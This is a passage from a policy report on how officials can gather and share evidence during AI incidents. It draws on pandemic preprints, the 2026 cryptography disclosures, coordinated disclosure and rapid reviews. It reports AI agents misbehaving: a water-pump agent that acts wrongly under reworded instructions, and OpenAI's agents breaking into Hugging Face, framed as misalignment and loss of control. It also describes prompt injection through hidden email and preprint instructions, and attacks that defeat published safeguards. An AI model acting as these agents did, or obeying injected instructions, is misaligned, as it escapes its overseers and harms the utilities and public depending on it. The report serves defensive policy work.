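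After 72 hours, the developer has searched its logs and found the behaviour at four of the 31 water companies that use the agent. Engineers at one of them have confirmed that the pumps' physical limits would have prevented a complete loss of supply, so the danger is low pressure in some districts. The developer has also produced a fix, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The agent didn't misbehave in 300 runs of the original task, but it misbehaved in nine of another 300 when the team reworded the instructions. Officials can tell the other 27 companies that they may keep using the agent to plan repairs, as long as a person makes every change to the pumps.

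## Preprints, open data and the case for secrecy

The university laboratory that tested the pump agent sent its logs, settings and simulation privately to the government. If it had posted them online, other engineers might have found the engineer's password before the officials' team did, but a criminal could have learned which instructions make the agent misbehave. During the pandemic, scientists mostly chose to publish. In late 2026, two AI companies that had found weaknesses in the cryptography protecting the internet told the US government and kept their methods secret.

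People who call for openness in an emergency may want researchers to post papers before peer review, publishers to drop paywalls, or data holders to release the underlying data. The pandemic tested all three, and the release of one data file probably did the most good.

### The virus genome

That file was the genome of the new coronavirus, about 30,000 letters long. At least one Chinese laboratory had the complete sequence by 2 January 2020. On 3 January, China's National Health Commission forbade laboratories to publish anything about the virus without permission. A team led by Zhang Yongzhen in Shanghai had the complete sequence on 5 January. Despite the order, Zhang's collaborator Edward Holmes, in Sydney, posted the team's sequence on a public website on 11 January. The next day the authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification".

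The genome could have been public two weeks earlier. Documents that members of the US Congress released in 2024 show that a researcher in Beijing sent an almost identical sequence to GenBank, a US government database, on 28 December 2019. GenBank's staff asked for missing technical details, got no reply and never published the sequence.

Scientists used the sequence almost immediately. By 13 January, the Charité hospital in Berlin had written instructions for a diagnostic test, and the American company Moderna and US government scientists had settled the design of a vaccine. Neither group needed a sample of the virus. The first volunteer received the vaccine on 16 March, 65 days after Holmes's post.

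Officials were holding back the genome, so faster peer review would not have made it public any sooner. The equivalent in an AI incident is a copy of the model or its logs, which a company can hold back just as easily.

### Preprints and paywalls

On 31 January 2020 Wellcome, a British research charity, published a pledge signed by major publishers, funders and research institutes. Journals would make papers about the new coronavirus free to read, at least for the length of the outbreak. Researchers would post their findings before peer review, send them to WHO as soon as they submitted to a journal, and share their data as quickly and widely as possible. Journals would not hold the early posting against them.

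The signatories' promise on paywalls had the most visible effect. Fraser, Brierley and colleagues counted more than 125,000 papers on COVID-19 by the end of October 2020, of which over 80,000 were free to read (*The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research*, 2021). This probably helped doctors and scientists at poorer institutions most. A minister's adviser can usually get a paper through a university library the same day, so a paywall delays government by hours at most.

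Peer review takes months. In the life sciences, the median gap between a preprint and the journal version was 166 days. *Changes in health communication in the age of COVID-19* cites a figure that 93% of the studies on the 2003 SARS outbreak appeared in journals after it had ended. Scientists rarely used preprints in earlier epidemics. They posted 10 about Ebola and 78 about Zika on bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology, during those outbreaks. In the first ten months of COVID-19, they posted 10,232 on bioRxiv and its medical sister site.

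Preprints made up about 35% of the COVID-19 literature by the end of April 2020 and about 25%, or 30,260 papers, by the end of October. Even so, *Enabling preprint discovery, evaluation, and analysis with Europe PMC* finds that only roughly 2–7% of COVID-19 journal articles had an earlier preprint. Journals had also become much faster. *Day-to-day discovery of preprint–publication links* cites a median of six days from submission to acceptance for papers on COVID-19, so reviewers may have had little time to check them.

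Most of the preprints that reached a journal kept their main conclusions. Brierley, Nanni and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic*, compared the abstracts of 184 preprints with the published versions. A main conclusion clearly changed in 17.2% of the COVID-19 papers and 7.2% of the others, but only one paper contradicted its earlier version. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* covers 152 trials posted in 2021, of which 119 later appeared in journals. More than half of those 119 differed from their preprints in some outcome, analysis, result or conclusion, but the main conclusion changed in only two.

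Both comparisons leave out the preprints most likely to be wrong, because a paper that no journal accepts has no published version to compare. When Brierley and colleagues collected their sample, journals had published only 4% of the COVID-19 preprints. An official reading a new preprint can't assume a 17% chance that its conclusion will change, because that figure covers only papers that journals accepted.

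### A withdrawn preprint on ivermectin

One such preprint appeared in November 2020. Researchers in Egypt reported that ivermectin, a cheap antiparasitic drug, had cut deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19 by up to 90%. No journal published the trial, but other scientists included it in reviews that combined the results of many studies, and campaigners for the drug cited those reviews. One review found that ivermectin roughly halved deaths. After its authors removed the Egyptian trial and others with serious problems, the benefit disappeared.

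Jack Lawrence, a medical student in London, exposed the problem after guessing that "1234" was the password to the locked file of patient records the researchers had put online. Some patients had died before the trial's stated start date, and dozens of records looked like copies of one another. The preprint server withdrew the paper on 14 July 2021, eight months after posting it. A month later, American pharmacies were filling more than 88,000 ivermectin prescriptions a week, compared with about 3,600 before the pandemic. The preprint was one of several causes of the increase, but withdrawing it did not undo the public's belief in the drug.

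Peer review is not a sufficient safeguard, since reviewers at *The Lancet* passed the Surgisphere study, whose data nobody outside the company could inspect. Lawrence could show what was wrong with the ivermectin trial because he had the records. Data this easy to check was not the norm; Brierley and colleagues found limited data availability in 38% of the papers they examined, with little difference between COVID-19 and other subjects. An official choosing between a reviewed paper without data and an unreviewed one with data may be safer with the unreviewed one, provided someone has a day to examine it.

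### What AI companies leave out

AI researchers adopted preprints long before the pandemic. They post most of their papers on arXiv, a free server, often months before a conference accepts them. A pledge like Wellcome's would therefore help a government very little in an AI incident, because its advisers can already read the papers on the day they are posted.

Advisers struggle to find the useful preprints. arXiv now receives more than 20,000 papers a month across all its fields. In October 2025 its computer science section announced that it would no longer take review articles or position papers (papers arguing for a view) unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. Language models had made such papers quick to write, and moderators were receiving hundreds a month. The moderators described most of the reviews as little more than annotated bibliographies.

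The rule doesn't affect papers that report new experiments, so a laboratory that reproduces a dangerous behaviour can still publish within days. But if an expert responds to an incident by writing a careful ten-page overview of what is known about agents and industrial controls, that paper would have to wait for peer review or appear somewhere officials are less likely to look. The restriction is reasonable in normal times, though an exception for emergencies might be worthwhile.

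Most of the missing evidence is in company files that no change in academic publishing will make public. These include the transcripts of OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's test runs and the records of who saw which alert. Companies have also become more careful about the research they do publish. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for generative AI papers it considered strategically important.

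Companies also leave out attempts that found nothing. If a developer spends a month attacking a safeguard without success, outsiders rarely learn about it, although the result would help an official judge how alarming a later success is. The researchers who reviewed Anthropic's work on cryptography in November 2026 asked AI companies for this kind of information.

### Three disclosures about cryptography

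Cryptography protects data by relying on mathematical problems that are too hard to solve in a reasonable time. Banks, websites and phones use it to keep messages private and to prove who sent them. Large quantum computers, which do not exist yet, could solve some of these problems, so the US standards agency NIST has approved "post-quantum" methods based on different mathematics. Organisations are gradually adopting these methods. In the second half of 2026, AI models found weaknesses in several kinds of cryptography, and the companies involved disclosed them in very different ways.

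| Finding | What it affects | Who learned of it early | What the public received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on HAWK and a shortened form of AES (July) | No system in use | – | A description of both attacks |
| Attack on lattice problems (November) | Post-quantum standards, in theory only | Outside cryptographers and the US government | The results, with an independent assessment |
| Weaknesses found by Anthropic and OpenAI (December) | Some cryptography now in use | The US government, which told Britain | A warning, without the algorithms or methods |

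The July attacks on HAWK and AES were an easy case for openness because neither put a working system at risk, and Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described both openly. HAWK is only a proposed method for digital signatures. AES is the most widely used method for scrambling data, but the attack worked only on a version with some of its steps removed.

Anthropic was more cautious in November, after it found a new attack on lattices, the grid-like mathematical structures behind several post-quantum standards. On 16 November it gave the results to several outside cryptographers who belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 that advises on how to disclose a break and whom to tell. Anthropic published the work on 30 November. The panel's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published the same day,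 found that the attack needs far more computation than known methods. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on a quantum computer, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the weakest version of the standards.

The attack matters in the longer term because, if engineers enlarged the standards in a certain way, their security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than experts had believed. The panel expects someone to improve the attack soon. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, since a far smaller quantum computer could break the older methods. Woollacott (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had also advised organisations to keep to their timetables. Within two days of publication, outsiders had a fairly clear idea of how worried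 to be.

On the same day, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography "currently in use", but didn't say what the discoveries were (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Reporters could not tell whether the agencies meant the lattice attack. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technology chief, settled that question on 3 December, saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had heard about it from the Americans through classified channels, and Whitehouse would not name the algorithms.

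Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed their part in a joint statement on 5 December, saying they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the US government (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had consulted officials on what to reveal and when, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Without those dates, outsiders cannot tell whether the government took a week or three months to warn anyone.

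### The case for withholding the method

The argument for secrecy depends on four claims: publishing the method would help attackers, defenders cannot repair the weakness quickly, the secret will last long enough to be useful, and defenders can act on a warning without the details. If any of these is false, secrecy loses most of its value.

Publication helps attackers only if it gives them something they don't have. The published coronavirus genome gave laboratories the means to build the virus, and in February 2020 a Swiss team did so within a week of receiving the DNA fragments. This added little danger, because the virus was already spreading from person to person. The same reasoning does not apply to the December findings. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which suggests that an attack takes a state's resources, but some states have those resources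 and a motive. The NSA said that adversaries were already storing encrypted data to read later. If the weakness makes such data readable, a published method would help those adversaries immediately, and no later upgrade could protect the data they have already copied.

Repairs will be slow. A software company can send out a fix overnight, but replacing a cryptographic method means changing websites, bank cards, factory equipment and satellites that belong to thousands of organisations. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching to new methods in the first half of 2027. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030, and a US executive order gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish.

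It is much less certain how long the secret will last. Two companies found weaknesses within a few months of each other, and they point out in their own statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, also doubts that anyone can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few companies. She is a Turing Award-winning cryptographer and the co-founder of a company that sells encryption products. She supports caution about disclosure but opposes slowing the research, arguing that a slowdown would not stop an adversary from making the same discovery.

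Suppose, for illustration, that each month there is a 5% chance that a hostile laboratory finds the same weakness. The chance that none has found it by the end of June 2027, about seven months away, is 0.95⁷, or 70%. By the end of 2030, after 49 months, it is 0.95⁴⁹, or 8%. Secrecy would then give fairly good protection to organisations that move next spring, but hardly any to those that wait for the official deadline. Secrecy is worthwhile only if the warning makes organisations move faster.

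For cryptography, a warning without details may well be enough. The companies and agencies recommend adopting the post-quantum standards, whichever algorithm is weak. A hospital's computer department can start on that without reading a proof. In its guidance, the NSA also lists several older methods that operators of sensitive US networks should find and remove, without saying that any of them is broken.

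In most AI incidents, a warning needs some technical detail to be useful. If officials told water companies only that "an AI agent" had a serious flaw, the companies would not know whether to switch off the pump agent, the billing assistant or neither. They would need at least the product's name and version and the conditions under which it misbehaves, but probably not the exact wording that triggers the behaviour. Officials can usually publish some details and withhold others, and they can work out in advance which facts each group of recipients needs.

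### What half a warning costs

The December warning also caused confusion, partly because secrets had been leaking for weeks. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes vague social media posts by employees and researchers who claimed to have seen the findings. On 26 November, *Nature* published an article speculating about a breakthrough. When the review group's website appeared a few days later with a list of famous cryptographers and a promise of a statement, some people took it as proof of a catastrophe. In *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, Otto (2026) reported on 29 November that no public evidence confirmed a practical break.

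The official announcements then seemed to contradict each other. On 2 December the NSA told operators of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their upgrades, while a joint statement from the NSA and two other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The two can be consistent, because work that takes years has to start well before the danger arrives, but readers who didn't know which algorithms were weak couldn't see this. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the severity. Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found specialists telling businesses to hurry to upgrade while also saying they had seen no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption.

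By 5 December a US official was assuring reporters that "People don't need to hoard food." The companies, the White House and the director of national intelligence all put out statements that day. The companies' statement said that the discoveries were separate from the lattice work and that the new standards were safe, two facts that had been missing on 2 December. Neither would have helped an attacker much. If the agencies had included both from the start, they could have avoided much of the confusion and still kept the secret.

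*How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) draws a different lesson, that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. It argues that journalists and commentators should have waited for the disclosure and consulted independent cryptographers and standards bodies. This is good advice for anyone who can follow it, but a government can't rely on reporters to stay silent once dozens of people know that something is coming. The longer the government says nothing, the more of the public's information comes from people who are guessing.

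### Coordinated disclosure and traffic-light labels

For decades, computer security has used a compromise between publishing and secrecy called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in a product tells its maker privately. The maker confirms the flaw, writes a fix and sends it to users, and then both publish. If several products share the flaw, a neutral coordinator may contact all the makers, so that one company's announcement doesn't expose the customers of the others.

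The researcher also sets a deadline, because makers used to ignore reports that nobody else could see. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, gives 90 days. If the maker releases a fix in time, the team normally waits another 30 days for users to install it before publishing the details. If the maker misses the deadline, the team publishes anyway. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, allows 45 days by default.

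A 90-day deadline works well for a jailbreak of a model that runs only on its developer's computers. When Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, only Anthropic could repair them, and it had a new classifier running within three weeks, well under 90 days. The deadline works poorly for open-weight models, because the developer cannot change the copies that people have already downloaded. The December weaknesses are even harder to handle this way, because they have no single maker and most of the world would still be exposed after 90 days.

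Cryptography needs a longer timetable, but it still needs one. The companies and the government have not said when, or under what conditions, they will publish the methods. They could tie publication to a measure of progress, such as the share of important systems that have moved to post-quantum encryption, and set a fixed date for reviewing the decision if progress stalls. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, which suggests that progress can be measured.

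People who hold confidential information need to know whom they may tell while it remains secret. Security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol for this, a set of labels maintained by an international association of incident-response teams. The right-hand column shows how the labels apply to the pump agent.

| Label | Who may see the document | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the people who receive it directly | The exact instructions that make the agent misbehave |
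| Amber + strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | The names of the four affected water companies |
| Amber | The same, plus the organisation's clients who need it | The settings each water company should change |
| Green | Others in the same professional community, but not the public | Signs of misbehaviour that operators can look for in their logs |
| Clear | Anyone | Advice that a person should approve every change to the pumps |

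The labels work best when the sender splits the information into separate documents. If one report contains both the trigger and the advice on pumps, the whole report becomes red, and an official who receives it may not forward it to the engineer who could use the advice. The labels have no legal force and do not replace government secrecy rules. An official who learns of a weakness through classified channels, as the NCSC did, cannot simply mark the useful part green and pass it on.

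### Who checks a secret finding

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from catching mistakes, as they did with the Surgisphere study and the ivermectin trial. For the December weaknesses, the public must rely on statements from two companies, the US government and the NCSC. Whitehouse's confirmation is useful because he put another country's reputation behind the claim. But the NCSC heard about the discovery from its American partner, and Whitehouse did not say how the NCSC had checked it, so the confirmation may not be independent.

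Some findings are easy to check without many reviewers. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that one person can check a complete attack that runs in a few hours, like the July attack on a weaker version of HAWK, by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the keys. Outsiders could even test such an attack without seeing the method, by generating a hundred new key pairs, sending the company the public keys and counting how many of the secret keys it sends back.

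That test would fail for an attack that is faster than earlier ones but still takes too much computation to run, so someone would have to read the proof. Software can verify each logical step, but as Green points out, human experts still have to judge whether the proven statement means what people think it means. If the December attacks are of this kind, a few government mathematicians may not be enough, since many leading specialists work at universities.

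The November disclosure showed how to include outside experts. Anthropic gave a panel of outside cryptographers two weeks with the lattice results, and they confirmed the company's view that the attack was no practical danger to today's systems, so the public heard this from named specialists as well as from the company. But Anthropic chose when to call on the panel and which results to show it, and the panel attracted rumours because it appeared in the middle of a crisis. A permanent panel that met every month, with members cleared to see classified work and free to publish a disagreement about severity, would avoid most of these problems. Its meetings would not cause rumours because they would be routine.

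Reviewers working in secret can still be wrong, and outsiders will later want to find out who knew what. The companies could publish a digital fingerprint of their full write-up now, like the one proposed earlier for an agent's logs. When they release the document, anyone could confirm that it is the version they had in December 2026, unless the weakness is in the method used to make the fingerprint.

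## Rapid reviews of published research

While officials wait for a company's logs, they can find out what researchers already know about similar systems. An adviser who relies on one paper may pick a result that nobody else can repeat. Medical researchers guard against this by writing systematic reviews, which assess all the studies on a question together. Marshall, Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*, cite an average of 67 weeks from registering the plan for a systematic review to publishing the review. Reviewers can produce a rapid review in days or weeks by shortening some of the steps.

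### Steps and shortcuts

A full review begins with a precise question and a protocol, a written plan that makes it harder for reviewers to change their methods after seeing the results. The reviewers search several databases, read the abstracts of everything they find, and read the promising papers in full. They copy the results into a standard form and judge how far to trust each study. If the studies are similar enough, they combine the figures statistically in a meta-analysis. Finally, they rate how certain the overall answer is.

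The right-hand column below follows the advice in *Rapid Reviews* (Garritty, Hamel and Nussbaumer‐Streit, 2026), a tutorial based on guidance from Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical research.

| Step | Full review | Rapid review |
|---|---|---|
| Question | May cover many treatments and outcomes | One narrow question, with at most seven main outcomes |
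| Search | Many databases, plus unpublished studies | At least two databases, often with limits on date or language |
| Screening | Two people separately read every abstract, then every promising paper | Two people read about 20% of the abstracts, and one reads the rest if they agree well enough |
| Copying out results | Two people work separately | One person does it and another checks |
| Judging each study | Two people work separately | One person does it and another checks |
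| Rating certainty | All the main results | Only the results that matter most to the decision |

Cochrane's method still allows up to six months, far too long for an AI incident. But reviewers spend much of a review waiting for colleagues and editors or attending to other commitments. In 2020 Justin Clark and colleagues at Bond University in Australia finished a full systematic review in two weeks by using software for the repetitive steps and putting other work aside.

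### How often shortcuts change the answer

Marshall and colleagues recalculated the main result of each of 2,512 Cochrane reviews as if the reviewers had used a shortcut. Searching only PubMed, the main free database of medical research, changed the results least, but in about 10% of the reviews the estimated effect of the treatment still changed by more than a fifth or no data remained. Using only the largest trial changed the estimate by at least 30% in a third of the reviews. Ignoring studies more than five years old left about half of the reviews with no usable data. None of the shortcuts consistently made treatments look better or worse.

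Decision-makers seem willing to accept about as much error as the PubMed search produces. Marshall and colleagues cite a survey of 556 guideline developers and policymakers in which the median respondent would tolerate a 10% risk of a wrong answer in return for speed.

Having only one person screen papers saves about 60% of the screening time. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* cites an experiment in which one person reading abstracts missed 13% of the relevant studies on average, compared with 3% for two people. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews* puts the median share of relevant studies missed by a single screener at 5%, with a range from 0 to 58%, and cites a study in which single screening substantially changed the conclusions in three of six cases.

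Comparisons of finished reviews are more reassuring. Marshall and colleagues cite 16 pairs of rapid and full reviews on the same topics, and in two pairs the conclusions differed in important ways. According to *Methods for Developing Evidence Reviews in Short Periods of Time*, rapid assessments of new medicines for Scotland reached much the same conclusion as slower ones by NICE, the English body, in 20 of 21 cases.

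Reviews can disagree for reasons other than a missed paper. *A scoping review of rapid review methods* describes a rapid review and a full review of burn dressings whose literature searches covered the same dates. The rapid review concluded that potato peel worked, but the full review concluded that it didn't. The type of question also matters. In an experiment that compared each of three full reviews with three rapid ones, the researchers thought the rapid method might do for focused clinical questions but were more doubtful about complex public health programmes (*Some Interventions to Shift Meta-Norms Are Effective for Changing Behaviors*). A rapid review is better suited to a question like "Does this filter stop this attack?" than to "Are AI agents safe in public utilities?"

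### Reviews during the pandemic

Researchers produced many reviews during the pandemic. *Analysis and Evaluation of COVID-19 Web Applications for Health Professionals* counts 843 documents on COVID-19 with "systematic review" in the title between 9 February and 7 August 2020, more than four a day.

Many reviews of COVID-19 research were poor, and many repeated one another. Helliwell, Thompson and colleagues (2022), in *Duplication and nonregistration of COVID‐19 systematic reviews*, examined 31 reviews of treatments from the first half of 2020. Only four had registered a protocol in a public database, where other teams could have seen that the work was under way, and duplication affected 15 of the 31. *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19) pandemic*, an assessment of the first 18 systematic reviews on the disease, rates confidence in all of them as "critically low". *COVID-19 meta-analyses*, a later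 assessment of 348 reviews, gives only 8.9% a high rating. These ratings depend partly on paperwork such as registration, so a review with a low rating may still have reached the right conclusion, but an official could not safely rely on it without checking.

Some governments paid for a service that answered their questions. The Wales COVID-19 Evidence Centre, which ran from 2021 to 2023, worked with the officials and doctors who needed each answer, and its rapid reviews took one to two months. *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely* reports that Cochrane's rapid reviews for COVID-19 guidance took three to six months.

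Living reviews were probably the more important invention for a long emergency. Reviewers repeat the search at regular intervals and update the answer when new studies appear. One living review of COVID-19 drugs in *The BMJ* covered 23 trials when it was first published in July 2020 and 196 by April 2021. A doctor could return to the same page instead of choosing between competing reviews.

Even so, one large, well-run trial with a clear result was sometimes enough to act on before any review was published. The NHS started using dexamethasone when the RECOVERY trial announced that it saved lives. WHO issued its guidance on steroids, together with a meta-analysis of seven trials, 78 days later, on 2 September 2020.

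### The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

Two standing bodies review AI research for governments, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, leads or co-leads both.

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the next in February 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Specialists reviewed early drafts, and then government nominees, senior scientists, companies and civil society groups commented on a combined version. The writers had full control of the content and made no policy recommendations. Planning began in February 2025, about a year before publication, and the report covers evidence up to December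 2025.

By October 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues had concluded that the field of AI was "moving too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", so they began publishing shorter Key Updates to *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The first covered what AI systems could do and what this meant for several risks (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). The second, published on 25 November, covered technical safeguards and risk management (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Second key update*, 2025).

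Events still overtook the 2026 edition. It defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, and judged that current systems lacked the abilities to pose that risk. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped them, so the judgement may have been correct, but an official relying only on the report in July would have had little warning that agents could do so much. During an incident, the report is most useful as background, for example on why safeguards fail or what tests can't show. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticises the first edition for concentrating on technical ways of reducing risk. In an incident at a water company, manual valves and night-shift staff may matter as much as anything inside the model, and officials will need other experts to advise them on those.

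The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is newer. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel first met on 3 March and released a preliminary report on 1 July. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the report's seven areas, from the science of AI to child safety. The panel warned that governments may have no time left to act once the evidence is conclusive.

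On 21 September, 62 days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief drew on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. It concluded that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, and it made no recommendations.

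Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated a failure of security and oversight as a property of the model. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), does say that basic cybersecurity practices "were overlooked", but it describes the agents' goals as the graver concern. If the fault lay mainly in OpenAI's test environment, the remedy is for officials to make OpenAI repair it, but if current training methods tend to produce such agents, other companies' models need attention too.

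The panel's main contribution is its international reach. Its members come from every region, and a country with no AI institute can use its work without relying on the United States or Britain. But the panel worked from other people's investigations, so officials shouldn't treat agreement between the two bodies as fully independent confirmation. Neither body offers to answer an official's specific question within two days.

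### Why AI studies are hard to combine

Limiting a review to recent papers does less harm in AI than in medicine, because AI systems change quickly. Researchers can pool dexamethasone trials from different countries because the drug is the same in each. An AI model may no longer be available by the time a second study of it would start. Developers replace models within months and change the safeguards on existing ones even more often, so ten papers on the same product may describe ten different systems. A five-year-old result about a particular model is therefore mostly of historical interest.

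The tests differ as well, because research teams choose their own prompts, tools and definitions of success. Bengio and colleagues noted in the October 2025 update that rewording the questions in a test could reduce a model's performance by as much as 65%. Test questions also leak into training data, so a model may do well because it has seen the answers.

Averaging results is often the wrong calculation. In the US government's tests of agent hijacking, existing attacks worked 11% of the time and new ones 81%. A meta-analysis might report about 46%, which is far from both rates. A criminal will choose the attack that works best, so a reviewer assessing a safeguard should look for the strongest credible attack on it. Missing a paper is therefore more serious than in medicine, where one small trial among twenty rarely changes the overall result. If only one published paper describes a successful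 attack, and AI papers are as easy to overlook as medical ones, a single screener has about a 13% chance of missing it and two screeners about 3%.

Developers also write a large share of the relevant research. UNRIC's *AI explained*, a UN summary of the panel's preliminary report, notes that many safety assessments come from the companies that make the technology. Company researchers have access that outsiders lack, so excluding their work would discard some of the best evidence. Reviewers can record who did each study and give more weight to results that go against the authors' interests. For example, a developer's paper showing how it broke its own safeguard deserves more trust than one reporting how well the safeguard held.

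### Language models as reviewers

Language models can read thousands of abstracts in minutes, but how accurately they identify relevant studies depends heavily on their instructions. In *Development of Prompt Templates for Large Language Model–Driven Screening in Systematic Reviews*, Christian Cao and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on abstracts from ten medical reviews. It missed about half of the relevant studies when given simple instructions, but only 2.3% on average when the instructions were carefully developed, though more than 13% in the worst case.

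Later in 2025 Cao and other colleagues described a system called otto-SR in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. It missed 3.3% of relevant studies, while pairs of human reviewers missed 18.3%. It extracted data correctly 93.1% of the time, compared with 79.7% for people. The team then used it to redo and update 12 Cochrane reviews in two days. However, the people who built the system also tested it, and the human pairs did far worse than those in the earlier experiment, who missed only 3%. Otto-SR was about as accurate as those earlier pairs and much faster. Current models are much more capable than the ones in both studies.

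Asking a model to name the relevant papers from memory is much riskier. Jake Linardon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write short literature reviews on three mental health conditions and found that it had invented 35 of its 176 references, or about 20%. It invented far more on the two less-studied conditions than on depression, which suggests that questions about a new kind of AI failure may also produce many invented references. Letting the model search real databases should reduce the problem, but somebody still has to open every paper that supports the answer. Garritty and colleagues (July 2026) accept language models for tasks such as screening and drafting, provided that people check the output.

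In an AI incident, the reviewing tool may be the same kind of system as the one under investigation, or even the same model. Its developer then has an interest in the review's findings, and the fault that caused the incident might also affect the review. Other risks apply to any AI review. Papers about hijacking AI agents often print the malicious instructions in full, and an AI reviewer might follow them. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 preprints containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise the paper. A model with strict safeguards may also refuse to summarise a paper on hacking, and if nobody notices, the review will omit that paper.

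A team can limit these risks by using models from two developers, neither of them the company involved, and giving the models no tools beyond reading and writing text. It can also add ten papers it already knows to be relevant to the set being screened. If a model rejects two of them, the team should read the abstracts itself.

### A 48-hour review of a safeguard

Suppose criminals have started sending water companies emails with hidden instructions, hoping to take over the pump agent. The developer adds a filter and says it blocks 99% of such emails. At 9 a.m. on Monday, an official asks whether the filter is safe. The official, the team and the numbers of papers in the timetable are invented, but the research is real.

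| Time | Work |
|---|---|
| Monday, 9–11 a.m. | Agree on a narrower question with the official and write a one-page protocol |
| 11 a.m.–1 p.m. | Search arXiv, a database of conference papers, and the websites of developers and government institutes for work since January 2025; this finds 600 items |
| 2–7 p.m. | Two people each read all 600 abstracts, at 30 seconds apiece, and a language model reads them too; any paper that one of the three selects goes forward, 40 in all |
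| Tuesday, 8 a.m.–1 p.m. | Read the 40 papers and keep 12; one person records the results of each and the other checks them |
| 2–5 p.m. | Judge the studies, mainly by whether the attackers knew about the defence and could adapt to it |
| 5–7 p.m. | Ask an outside specialist to look for a missing paper or a mistake |
| 7–10 p.m. | Write the answer, for a last check and delivery by 9 a.m. on Wednesday |

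The first two hours may save the most time, because the team can use them to replace "Is it safe?", which has no literature, with a question researchers have studied, such as "How often do attackers who know about such a filter still take over the agent?" The team keeps two human screeners, even though this takes longer, because one overlooked attack could reverse the answer. It saves time by searching only papers published after a set date and by dividing the full papers among its members.

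The most useful paper is *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, some of whom worked for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions, adapting their methods to each one. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never worked.

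The finished page uses the four levels of GRADE, a medical scale for the certainty of evidence that runs from high to very low:

> **Question:** Will the new filter stop criminals from taking over the pump agent through hidden instructions in emails?
>
> **Answer:** The filter won't be enough by itself. It will probably stop simple attacks, but a skilled attacker who keeps trying is likely to get through.

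| Finding | Confidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers can get past filters of this kind | High | They beat most of 12 published defences, and government testers raised their success rate against an agent from 11% to 81% |
| The filter will stop many simple, copied attacks | Moderate | Several studies agree, but mostly by the designers of the filters |
| Having a person approve every pump change would limit the damage | Moderate | The approval works even if the filter fails, but tired operators may approve too readily |
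| The filter blocks 99% of attacks | Very low | The only source is the developer's own unpublished test |

> We skipped work from before 2025 and papers in languages other than English. This answer would change if skilled outsiders who know how the filter works attacked it for several days and failed.

The official can act on this without waiting for the exact failure rate. The water companies can use the filter but keep a person in charge of the pumps while testers attack the real product. In the earlier pump timetable, where access and checking took five days, a review this fast would have given officials grounds for a precaution three days before the other evidence was ready.

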